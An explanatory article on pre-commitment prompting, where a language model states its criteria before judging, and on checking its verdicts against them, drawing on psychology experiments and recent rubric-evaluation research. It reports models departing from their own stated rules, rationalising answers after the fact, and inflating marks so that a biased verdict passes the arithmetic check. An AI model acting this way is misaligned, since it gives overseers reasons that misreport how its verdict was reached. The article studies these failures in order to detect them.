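# Pre-commitment prompting: having a language model state its criteria before it answers, and checking whether it applies them

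## What pre-commitment prompting is and why it might work

Pre-commitment prompting means instructing a language model to write down its criteria for a good answer or decision before it gives one. The criteria stay in the conversation, so a reader or a program can later check the answer against them. The method suits decisions that call for judgement, such as grading essays or ranking applicants, where nobody can look up the right answer.

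Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two research proposals. Before showing a model either proposal, an employee asks how it would choose between them. The model replies that it would score each proposal out of ten for the soundness of its methods, the public benefit if the work succeeds, and value for money. It would weight these scores 50%, 30% and 20%, and fund the proposal with the higher total. The employee then pastes in the proposals. The model gives Proposal A scores of 8, 5 and 5, gives Proposal B scores of 6, 9 and 7, and recommends A because its methods are more rigorous. The employee calculates the weighted totals and gets 6.5 for A and 7.1 for B, so the model should have recommended B under its own rule.

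The method therefore has three steps. First, the model writes its stated criteria, the standards it sets down in its own words. In the example, the weights and the instruction to fund the higher total form the decision rule, the part of the criteria that fixes how they combine into one answer. These criteria are also candidate-blind, because the model wrote them before seeing either proposal. Second, the model gives its verdict, which is the final score, choice or answer that the criteria were meant to determine. The third step compares the verdict with the criteria. Here it exposes reasoning drift, a departure from what the criteria imply that occurs between stating them and reaching the verdict. Without the sum at the end, the employee would have had a recommendation with criteria, marks and a plausible reason, and no sign that anything was wrong with it.

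Pre-commitment prompting resembles several more familiar techniques, most closely chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A free chain of thought mixes standards with evidence. The model can bring up rigour while discussing a rigorous proposal and public benefit while discussing a useful one. It need not settle all its standards before seeing the evidence, so there is no definite set to check the verdict against. In pre-commitment prompting, the model can still reason at any length in either step, but it must finish stating its standards in the first step, before it sees the evidence in the second.

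A rubric is a written list of grading criteria, often phrased as separate yes-or-no questions. Commonly, a person writes the rubric and a judge model, a language model used to score or compare text, applies it. A judge model that departs from the rubric has failed to follow an instruction, and the rubric remains the standard. But when a model departs from criteria it wrote itself, two of its own outputs conflict, and it isn't obvious which is wrong. The foundation's employee might conclude that the recommendation of A was a mistake, or equally that the weights were a poor first guess at what makes a proposal good and the model's reaction to the actual proposals was the better judgement.

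Self-critique reverses the order. The model answers first, then looks for faults in its answer and perhaps revises it. Because it chooses its standards after it has answered, it can choose ones that the answer already meets. This allows post-hoc rationalisation, the production of reasons to justify an answer that was reached on other grounds.

### The constructed-criteria experiments

Psychologists studied the same problem in people well before anyone studied it in language models. The usual precedent is *Constructed Criteria*, a 2005 paper by Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen on hiring discrimination. In its first experiment, evaluators considered a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some read about an applicant who was streetwise but had little formal education, and others read about one who was well educated but lacked street experience. The evaluators credited the man and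 the woman with the same strengths, but they considered a credential more important to the job when a male applicant had it.

In the third experiment, the one relevant to prompting, some evaluators had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared in that group. Uhlmann and Cohen inferred that shifting criteria were a cause of the discrimination. A year earlier, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) had described much the same habit in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*. Drawing on six studies, they argued that people who are inclined to judge by social group justify their choices with more acceptable criteria, and so appear unbiased.

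The hiring result did not replicate. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reran the first of the 2005 experiments together with one from a 2007 paper by the original pair. The originals had used small samples, but the new study was large enough to detect modest effects. It found no overall effect of the applicant's gender on the criteria. Male evaluators, who had discriminated most against women in the earlier work, now slightly favoured them. Their standardised difference (the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the ratings) was −0.128, where a positive number would mean a preference for men. For female evaluators it was 0.018, close to zero. Of 194 researchers who forecast the outcome, 184 expected male evaluators to favour men.

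Evaluators who rated themselves as highly objective did adjust the hiring criteria to suit one sex, but this time they favoured women. People may therefore still shift their criteria towards a preferred candidate, even when the preference itself has changed direction. This is weak evidence, because the pattern appeared in only one subgroup and ran opposite to the original. Tierney and colleagues did not rerun the commitment experiment, so its result has not been refuted, but in their larger study they did not find the bias that commitment was meant to prevent.

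Better evidence that commitment works in people comes from research on beliefs about child care. In Ebersole's doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), participants read about scientific studies comparing home care with day care for young children. One study assigned children to the two kinds of care at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Some participants had to say which method they thought was more valid before they learned the results. Those who didn't do this tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted what they already believed. Those who did showed no link between their prior beliefs and their ratings of the evidence, and they changed their minds more in response to the findings.

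Tierney and colleagues reanalysed these data, reproduced the effect, and examined how commitment produces it. One theory holds that people bend standards towards the conclusion they want. Another holds that people interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they already expect, regardless of what they want. The theories make different predictions for participants who believed home care was better but used day care or planned to, because their hopes and expectations conflicted. These participants' ratings followed their expectations. Commitment reduced the influence of expectations, which Tierney and colleagues attribute to it making what was being judged less ambiguous. They found no influence of hopes.

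The second theory is more useful for language models. If commitment worked only by restraining wishes, the human evidence would have little bearing on models, since it would be a stretch to say that a model wants Proposal A to win. But a model can have something like an expectation, in that it has learned to associate surface features of a text with a favourable judgement, and a settled standard leaves less room for such associations to affect the result. Even so, the analogy deserves little weight. Ebersole's participants committed to a single choice between two research methods, which is far simpler than a set of weighted criteria. People who have declared a standard may also stick to it partly because they dislike looking inconsistent, and we can't assume that a model has a counterpart to that motive.

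In Ebersole's other experiments, participants predicted how they would do on a hard anagram task, but some reported the prediction only after finishing it. Predictions reported beforehand were further from the actual scores, and the people who made them revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. A standard or forecast written down after the event is already influenced by it, which is the main argument for getting a model's criteria before its answer, and preferably before it has seen the candidates.

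### What the order of the text can and cannot guarantee

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probabilities for each new token depend on all the text before it. Given a request for criteria, $q$, the model first draws its criteria, $c$, from the distribution $P(c \mid q)$. It then receives the proposals, $x$, and draws its verdict, $v$, from $P(v \mid q, c, x)$.

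The first expression does not contain *x*. If the employee holds the proposals back, the model cannot have fitted its criteria to either of them, whatever its biases. This is like hiding the applicant's gender in the 2005 experiment, and it is the strongest guarantee the method offers. The employee loses it if she pastes the proposals into the same message as the request. The criteria then come from $P(c \mid q, x)$, and the model could have weighted methods heavily because Proposal A was strong on methods, even though it still states the criteria before the verdict.

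The second expression does contain *c*, which is the reason to expect the method to work. The model computes its verdict from an input that includes the criteria. In the text that models learn from, a list of criteria is usually followed by a judgement that at least claims to apply them, so listing the criteria should make a verdict consistent with them more probable. The criteria also let the model split up the task by marking one proposal on one criterion at a time. Each mark answers a narrower question than deciding at once what matters and which proposal has more of it.

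But the second expression also contains *x*, including details such as the order of the proposals, their length and how confidently they are written, so the verdict can depend on these as well as on the criteria. Ordinary software that stored the weights and computed the totals would have had to return B. A language model has no component that does this unless someone connects it to one. Its stated rule changes the probabilities of the words that follow but excludes none of them. In the example, the model went from the marks to a recommendation without working out the totals, and it seems to have relied on the most heavily weighted criterion instead of the whole rule. There is also evidence that a model's answer is sometimes settled before it writes any reasoning, in which case the criteria may have little effect on it.

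The model can still influence a verdict that obeys the rule, because it also awards the marks. Had it given Proposal A 10 for methods instead of 8, A's total would have risen to 7.5 and the recommendation would have passed the employee's check. Fixing the criteria in advance prevents an evaluator from changing what counts as merit to suit a candidate's qualities, which is the behavior Uhlmann and Cohen described. It does much less to prevent generous marking.

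### Adherence, repeatability and accuracy

People who hope that stated criteria will make a model "more consistent" may mean any of three properties. Adherence is how closely the model's verdict matches the one its stated criteria imply. Repeatability is how often the model gives the same verdict when someone reruns, reorders or rewords the same case. Accuracy is how closely the verdict agrees with a trusted reference, such as expert judgement.

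A model can have the first of these without the other two. Suppose the employee runs the grant decision many times, each in a new conversation, and the marks are always the same as before. In half the runs the model states the original weights, under which B wins. In the other half it gives 80% to methods and 10% to each of the others, and A wins by 7.4 to 6.4. Suppose too that in 95% of runs of either kind the model recommends the proposal its weights favor. Its adherence is high, but it recommends A half the time and B half the time, so its recommendation doesn't help the employee choose. If a panel of experts has judged B the better proposal, the model agrees with the panel in 50% of runs.

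A standard identity in probability shows where the instability comes from. Let *V* be 1 when the model recommends A and 0 when it recommends B. The variance of *V* over all runs splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid c)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[V \mid c])$$

Some of the variation in verdicts remains among runs with the same stated criteria, and the rest arises because the criteria change from run to run. Here the two parts are 0.0475 and 0.2025, out of a total of 0.25. Better adherence to the stated criteria would reduce only the first part, which is already small. Reducing the second requires steadier criteria, and a model that writes new criteria for every case has many chances to vary them. Pre-commitment prompting could therefore make verdicts less repeatable than a plain question would, if the plain question gets a stable answer.

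A model can also be repeatable without being accurate or adherent. If it states the original weights and recommends A every time, its answers are consistent, but they never follow its rule or match the panel's choice. A model can also be accurate without being adherent, if it states the methods-heavy weights, ignores them and recommends B. An employee who enforced the rule in that case would change a good recommendation to a bad one.

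The properties partly depend on each other. A model that always matches a fixed reference must also give the same verdict each time. A model with stable criteria, stable marks and perfect adherence will too, provided that its rule settles the case, but often the rule doesn't. If the model had listed its three considerations without weights, the case would have been underdetermined, meaning that the stated criteria permit more than one verdict, because A is ahead on methods and B on the other two. Either recommendation would then count as adherent, so a high adherence score would show only that the criteria were too loose to break.

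They also require different evidence to measure. The employee could check adherence from a single conversation with a calculator. To measure repeatability, she would have to run the case again several times, preferably with the proposals in the other order. To measure accuracy, she would need a reference from outside the model. For a decision like hers, there may be none until the funded project has succeeded or failed, and even then she would not know how the other proposal would have done.

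## Getting a model to state its criteria

The foundation's employee asked for criteria before she pasted in the proposals, and her open question left their form up to the model. The timing and openness of her question both affect what she can check afterwards and how good the criteria are likely to be.

### Timing, calls and format

A call is one request to a model and its reply. In the strictest arrangement, the model receives only the task in the first call and returns its criteria. In the second call, it receives the criteria and the candidates and returns its verdict. If the second call starts a new conversation, only the written list carries over. The employee can correct that list, give it to a different model, or apply it unchanged to twenty proposals. Using one call for everything is cheaper, but the criteria are then no longer candidate-blind.

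Some tasks have no candidates to evaluate. If the employee wants the model to draft a funding strategy, the model can state its criteria and then write the strategy in the same reply. But many current models reason privately before their visible reply, so the model may have already drafted a strategy when it lists the qualities of a good one. Asking for the criteria alone, in a separate call, makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

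The loosest format is a set of principles, such as "favour rigorous work with a clear public benefit". A model can apply principles to cases that nobody foresaw, but it can also present almost any recommendation as following them. Yes-or-no checks ("Does the proposal include a comparison group?") are easier to verify, though a barely adequate comparison group gets the same answer as an excellent one. Weights set how much each check counts. A full decision rule also specifies how to handle vetoes, ties and anything else the weights don't settle.

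Many rubrics have no rule for weighing their items or breaking ties. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model comparing two pieces of advice about hydration, both of which passed every item on the checklist. The list had no tie-break, so the model chose using a criterion of its own, healthy drinking habits. Another list required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge noted that both responses failed the quarterback requirement, then picked one because it met four items out of five. People wrote these two lists, but a model's own list can have the same gap. OpenRubric, one of the elicitation prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested, partly fills it by having the model sort its checks into hard constraints, core task, optional qualities and pitfalls.

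### A published prompt

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete two-call prompt, used as a baseline for the paper's own method. Under this prompt, the model writes evaluation criteria from the user's request alone, without answering the request or inventing details about any response. The model first notes the type of task, the form the output should take and any constraints in the request. Next it outlines what a strong response would need to cover and how responses are most likely to fail. From these notes it writes four to seven checks, each a self-contained question about one property of the response.

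The model must base every check on an explicit requirement, an inferred requirement or a likely failure. The checks must not reward length or polished formatting unless the request calls for them. For tasks with a right answer, the checks must not reveal the model's guess at that answer. The model replies with only the checks and one sentence about the expected form of the answer.

The sketch helps the model notice requirements that the user leaves unsaid. Someone who asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors probably won't mention rest breaks, and a model seems more likely to think of them while planning a tour than while listing what makes tours good in general. But a model with one good answer in mind may write checks that only that answer passes, which is presumably why the prompt forbids a guessed answer key.

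In the second call, the judge model receives the request, the checks and two candidate responses. For each check, it marks both candidates pass or fail and names the better one. It then names an overall winner. The prompt forbids extra criteria, but it doesn't require weights or include a formula for turning the marks into a winner. If one candidate passes two checks and the other passes two different ones, the marks don't determine which should win. Anyone adapting this prompt to grant proposals would need to add a request for weights and a tie-break before measuring adherence to the checks.

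### How self-written criteria compare with human ones

RubricBench is the most direct test of whether criteria obtained this way are good. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses drawn from existing preference datasets, each with a human label for the better one. Chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding 23.9%, science and mathematics 23.8%, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%. For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no checks without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only the checks both annotators agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six checks.

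Zhang and colleagues then ran each judge model in three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had generated from the request, and with the human rubric. They kept the model, prompts and settings fixed. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the judge's choice matched the human label.

| Judge model | Human rubric | Self-generated rubric | No rubric | Human minus self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
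| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 38.8 | 27.1 |

Most of the judges do roughly 27 points better with the human rubrics than with self-generated ones, and the gap is nearly as wide for the strong models as for the weak ones. Using a self-generated rubric instead of none helps much less, adding between 1.6 and 6.5 points for every judge except DeepSeek-v3.2.

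The scores without a rubric are low compared with the 50% expected from guessing because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that would mislead judges relying on surface features. They kept pairs in which the worse response was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, was better formatted or sounded more confident, along with pairs whose requests made several demands at once. They also had judge models write out evaluations, and kept pairs on which those evaluations contained two or more reasoning errors. A judge that favors length and polish will do worse than chance on such a set. Using its own rubric raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 11 points below chance to 8 above, but these results don't justify expecting a 19-point gain on ordinary pairs.

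Stating criteria first may not help at all on ordinary pairs. Across three more general benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% when it wrote its own. They suggest that criteria written from the request alone replaced an overall judgement that already worked well.

Even on RubricBench, the gain is uncertain. When Sun and colleagues ran five judges on the same pairs, the average score was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-written one. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 56.1% to 51.8% in their test, but rose from 40.2% to 46.7% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two teams used different elicitation prompts, which might explain the difference in rubric scores. But their no-rubric prompts are nearly identical, so the 16-point difference between the baselines has no obvious explanation. The advantage of human rubrics is better established,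 because both teams found it and its size, 22 to 28 points, exceeds any of these discrepancies.

The problem lies mostly in the criteria, since human judges also did much worse with model-generated rubrics. Zhang and colleagues had two people judge a random sample of 100 pairs. Their accuracy was 92% with human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy was 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with the generated ones.

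To find out what was wrong with the lists, they compared each generated rubric with the human one for the same request. Suppose the human rubric has $M$ items and the generated one has $K$. Let $H$ be the number of human items that at least one generated item matches, and let $u_k$ be 1 if generated item $k$ matches no human item and 0 otherwise. Then:

$$\text{Rubric recall} = \frac{H}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

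Suppose people wrote five checks and the model wrote seven, and two of the model's checks each matched a different one of the people's. Recall would be 40% (two of five), and the hallucination rate would be 71% (five of seven). Across the five generation methods tested, actual recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%, and hallucination rates ranged from 54.1% to 76.2%. CheckEval, the method with the highest recall, starts from broad criteria that people chose in advance.

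"Hallucination" is a harsh word for what this measures, because a sensible check counts as one if the annotators left it out, and they were supposed to leave out everything inessential. The matching was also strict, and the judgments of the model that did it matched those of human experts on 79% of a sample of 200 items. The recall figures are more worrying, because the models missed about half or more of what the annotators considered essential.

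The missing items often concern whether a response should do what the request asks. One user wanted generic Java code to convert any SQL query to a MongoDB query, which isn't realistic. The human rubric required a response to admit this and define a workable subset. The generated rubric required coverage of all cases and the use of particular programming tools, so the judge rejected the honest response and accepted one that falsely claimed full coverage. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The generated rubric favored a calculation at an assumed 3% over a question about the missing rate. On safety pairs, where the right response is often a refusal, Gemini-3-Flash scored 25% to 29% with self-generated rubrics and about 90% with human ones.

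Generating more criteria did not help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57%. Rounds of self-revision changed neither model's accuracy by more than about a point. Adding human-written checks raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4% with two checks and 85.3% with eight. Two human-written checks helped more than sampling extra rubrics, which suggests that repeated sampling produces variations on the same ideas and seldom the missing one.

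### Learning criteria from earlier choices

Sun and colleagues think that models write poor criteria because they list the virtues of good responses in general, such as clarity and completeness. Two competent responses will usually share these virtues, but a useful criterion separates responses that are close in quality. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, therefore looks for criteria in pairs of responses for which the better one is already known.

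The pairs come from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. For each pair, a model proposes two to six specific checks that the preferred response satisfies better than the other. After removing near-duplicates, the method stores the checks in a shared bank. For a request $x$ and responses $a$ and $b$, a judge model marks both responses on each check $i$. The score $z_i$ is the difference between the marks (1, 0 or −1), plus or minus 0.25 according to which response the judge thinks better on that check. The method then combines the scores:

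$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, a, b)$$

Here $w_i$ is the general importance of the check, $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to this request, and a positive total favours $a$. A small network estimates relevance from the words of the request. Training adjusts $w_i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ so that $F$ is well above zero when $a$ is the response people preferred.

Some pairs still come out wrong or only narrowly right. Sun and colleagues call these support pairs, after support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary between two classes in a standard classification method. For each pair, a model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, then proposes further checks to tell such responses apart. The method discards checks that carry little weight or duplicate others. After three rounds it freezes the bank, which holds about a thousand checks.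 For a new request, it picks the six most important checks before the judge sees any response, so the criteria are still candidate-blind.

With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, accuracy on RubricBench was 59.0% with self-written rubrics, 82.8% with the bank, and 83.1% with human-written rubrics. The bank averaged 80.6% across five judges. Replacing the contrastive question with the usual question of what makes a good response lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, which supports the diagnosis. An employee with records of past grants could easily use the contrastive question by showing a model pairs of funded and rejected proposals and asking what separates them.

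Although the learned bank and human rubrics nearly tied overall, one was right and the other wrong on 26.8% of the pairs, split almost evenly. The learned bank had no check for whether a response did the task, so it ranked a list of suggestions for improving a self-introduction above the rewritten version the user had asked for. It also scored 83.8% on safety, compared with 92.5% for human rubrics. HelpSteer3 is one of the datasets from which Zhang and colleagues drew RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the benchmark, but the two sets may still reflect the preferences of the same annotators. The bank was also distilled from tens of thousands of human choices, so the result shows that a model can apply good criteria fixed in advance, but leaves open whether it could have come up with them itself.

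### Weights from pairwise comparisons

The learned weights mattered more than any other component that Sun and colleagues tested. With the same six checks per request but equal weights, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. Someone without many past choices to learn weights from has to get them from the model. The obvious way is to ask for percentages, as in the 50/30/20 split for the grant proposals, but then the model has to compare all the criteria at once and assign a number to each.

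In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a model compare the criteria in pairs. For each pair, the model is asked which criterion matters more for the request at hand, or whether neither does, but not how much more it matters. The method asks twice, with the order reversed, and counts a preference only if both answers agree. It then fills a table in which the entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ greater than 1 if criterion $i$ matters more than criterion $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it matters less, and 1 otherwise. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the relevance scores in Support Vector Rubrics.

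If the table were perfectly consistent, each entry would equal the ratio of two weights, $w_i / w_j$. In general no set of weights reproduces every entry, so the method takes the table's principal eigenvector, a standard compromise that satisfies

$$A\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $A$ is the table and $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest eigenvalue. Suppose the foundation's model judges methods more important than public benefit, and both more important than value for money. With $\alpha = 2$, the table is:

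$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are about 49%, 31% and 20%, very close to those the model gave in the original example, and Proposal B wins again.

The eigenvalue also measures whether the answers are consistent. For $K$ criteria, it equals $K$ when the table is consistent and exceeds $K$ otherwise. In the example it is 3.05, slightly above 3, because the table doesn't weight methods four times as heavily as value for money, as it should if each step down the ranking halves the weight. If the model had ranked methods above benefit, benefit above value and value above methods, the eigenvalue would be 3.5 and the three weights would be equal. Yang and colleagues divide the excess over $K$ by $K - 1$, and then by the average result for random tables of the same size. If the final figure is above a threshold, they show the model its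 earlier answers and reasons and have it compare all the pairs again. They keep the new table only if it is more consistent than the old one.

On RubricBench, using the human rubrics with their weights removed, accuracy was 77.1% with equal weights, 77.8% with weights the model stated directly, and 79.5% with pairwise comparison. The pairwise method also did best on five other benchmarks. On two of those five, directly stated weights did worse than equal ones. These gains are small compared with the 18.5 points that Sun and colleagues lost by dropping their weights. One likely reason is that the RubricBench annotators had already cut inessential items, which left less for weighting to correct. Yang and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may make the results look slightly better than they are, although accuracy changed little once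 $\alpha$ was at least 2.

Seven checks need 42 questions per round, and the number of questions grows with the square of the number of checks. Asking about all the pairs at once would save money, but it lost most of the benefit on RubricBench and did worse than equal weights on another benchmark. The weights depend only on the request and the criteria, so a foundation with two hundred applicants would need to work them out only once.

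### Criteria that emerge from reading the answers

Pre-commitment prompting assumes that someone can say what matters before reading the answers. The classic objection comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on model outputs. In EvalGen, a model suggests criteria, the user edits them and grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool keeps the checks that best agree with those grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. Even participants who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their list as they saw more, and sometimes changed earlier grades.

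If good criteria depend on the outputs, a list written without seeing them will always be missing something. The grant model couldn't have included a criterion about leading survey questions until it processed a proposal that contained them. This objection is serious for people but weaker for models, which seem to gain less from seeing the answers. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had experts, ordinary users and five language models write criteria for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching, both before and after seeing an output. The experts added criteria in response to errors in the output and the ordinary users in response to gaps, but the models did neither. After seeing the output, all three groups converged on features that were present in it, and Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could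 tailor the criteria to a flawed response.

The usual reply to the objection is to revise the criteria on sample cases, then freeze them before judging the real ones. The foundation could try its list on last year's proposals, notice that the list doesn't cover leading questions, add a check for them and only then open this year's applications. Zhang and colleagues did something like this when they tested their human rubrics on held-out responses. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a version for cases with no past examples. A model writes and edits its own responses, compares them in pairs and uses the comparisons to revise the rubric, without seeing the responses it will later rank. *Support Vector Rubrics* follows the same pattern on a larger scale. *GenRubric* (2026), among others, instead trains the model that writes the rubric.

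Keeping the criteria fixed during scoring is a weaker safeguard on its own. *ActReview* (2026), a paper on training models to write useful peer reviews, uses a "candidate-aware" rubric that accounts for how models fail on the particular case and then stays fixed. This prevents the standard from shifting partway through scoring, but the standard could still have been fitted to a candidate beforehand. Using sample cases prevents that, provided they are separate from the cases to be scored.

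They don't remove drift altogether, since Shankar's participants kept finding new criteria as long as they kept grading. At some point the foundation will receive a proposal with a fault that its frozen list doesn't cover. It can record the fault and judge the proposal under the old list, or amend the list and judge every proposal again. Applying the amended list only to that proposal would bring back the shifting criteria that commitment was meant to prevent.

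### How much of a preference can be written down

People may be unable to list some of what they value in a piece of work, however many samples they study. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much they leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had made in the ordinary course of events, such as accepting a paper, merging a piece of code or voting for a joke. They used these to build 42 prediction tasks in seven fields.

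For each task they compared predictors of what people had preferred. One used only computer programs, for example to test whether code runs. Another added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. A third was a model trained directly on the texts and the recorded preferences, with no need to put anything into words. They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. The articulable share of a preference is then:

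$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on short stories in an online writing forum, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792, so the share is about 57%.

Overall, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more, and in some mathematics and software tasks the criteria missed over a quarter. Jokes were easier to explain than Spangher and colleagues had expected. Selections by expert editors and juries were the easiest to put into words and crowd votes the hardest, and criteria tended to capture less as more people took part in each decision. In academic publishing, criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58%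 for citations.

Spangher and colleagues could not close the gap by improving the list of criteria. They ran four methods of discovering criteria, optimised the wording, and used the rate of new discoveries to estimate how much they had yet to find. Stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria did not close the gap either. They also corrected for incidental features, such as a text's length and when it was posted, and did not find that these explained the gap. They stop short of calling the remainder tacit knowledge, since they have only ruled out other explanations, and the size of the gap depends partly on which model applies the criteria.

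These shares are generous estimates of what pre-commitment prompting can capture, because the criteria came from a long search through labelled examples, whereas a prompted model writes a handful from the request alone. On the story forum, the AUC was 0.607 with 8 criteria and 0.665 with 144, so the 8 criteria captured about 37% of the predictable preference, even with labels to guide the search.

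The loss affects actual choices. When the written criteria and the full model picked different papers as the most cited in a group, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. That doesn't mean a foundation should trust the full model, because citations and upvotes partly reflect fashion, and a rejected applicant can't contest a preference that nobody can put into words. But grant proposals probably resemble papers under peer review more than they resemble code, and if so, any list the model writes will omit much of what experienced reviewers respond to.

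## Checking one answer against the stated criteria

A person or a program can check an answer against written criteria, even though the criteria leave out part of what makes an answer good. The foundation's employee did this with one sum, because the model had given her weights, marks and a recommendation. Checking is harder when the criteria are loose prose, the verdict comes without marks, or the rule doesn't settle the case.

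### Parse, score, recompute

The check has five steps:

1. Split the stated criteria into separate items, and write the decision rule in a form that a program can compute.
2. Score each candidate on each item in isolation, without showing the scorer the verdict or the other scores.
3. Apply the decision rule to the scores to get the implied verdict.
4. Compare the implied verdict with the one the model gave.
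5. If they differ, flag the answer, have the model generate it again, or edit it.

Suppose a model has to choose between two replies to a customer. It states that it will weight accuracy at 0.5, brevity at 0.3 and tone at 0.2, and the replies receive these scores out of five:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Reply A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 |
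| Reply B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.6 |

B scores higher under the rule, so a model that chose A has drifted. Ordinary code can do the arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 reliably, but steps 1 and 2 are riskier. For example, one more point for A on accuracy would add 0.5 to its total and put it ahead, so a single disputable score can determine whether the check reports drift.

In the first step, each item should cover one requirement. A judge model given the item "accurate and well sourced" may find the facts right and the sources missing, but still pass the item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study of medical and scientific tasks, lists this among the recurring errors of weak checkers, along with giving credit for content that an answer only implies. The decision rule also needs care, because it isn't always a weighted sum. A veto must remove candidates before any weighing, and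 a priority order moves to the second item only if the candidates tie on the first. The Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit, which compares a model's stated rules with its later behaviour, also uses rules classified by type.

Judge models make fewer mistakes when they score requirements one at a time, but this takes more calls. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had judge models decide whether responses met particular requirements of an instruction. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on met and unmet requirements, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% with a separate call for each requirement and 70.4% with the whole checklist in one call. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%.

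Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found that judging all the items together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges became more lenient, especially on items early or midway through the list. A checker that handles a long list in one call may miss failures on the first few criteria, which are often the ones the model treated as most important.

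### When the criteria do not settle the case

Suppose the model had named accuracy, brevity and tone but given no weights. B wins under the original weights, but A wins by 3.7 to 3.2 under weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both sets of weights are compatible with what the model stated, so the case is underdetermined and neither choice counts as drift.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a general test. Let $x$ be the list of differences between A's scores and B's, here $(1, -3, 0)$, and let $W$ be the set of all weightings that the stated criteria allow. A's lead over B then lies somewhere in the interval

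$$\left[\;\min_{w \in W} w^{\top}x,\;\; \max_{w \in W} w^{\top}x\;\right]$$

If the whole interval is above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting. If it is all below zero, B does. Otherwise the criteria don't support either choice.

In the example, A's lead over B is the weight on accuracy minus three times the weight on brevity. A therefore wins only if accuracy counts more than three times as much as brevity, and a model that says only that accuracy matters most hasn't settled which answer wins. But it doesn't have to state exact weights. If it had said only that each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5, B would win, since even the weighting most favorable to A (0.5 on accuracy, 0.2 on brevity and 0.3 on the third criterion) leaves A behind by 0.1.

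If the stated criteria don't determine a winner, a judge that names one must have added a premise to them. Pan, Xia and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't declare the added premise. The term refers only to the judge's output, not to what happened inside the model.

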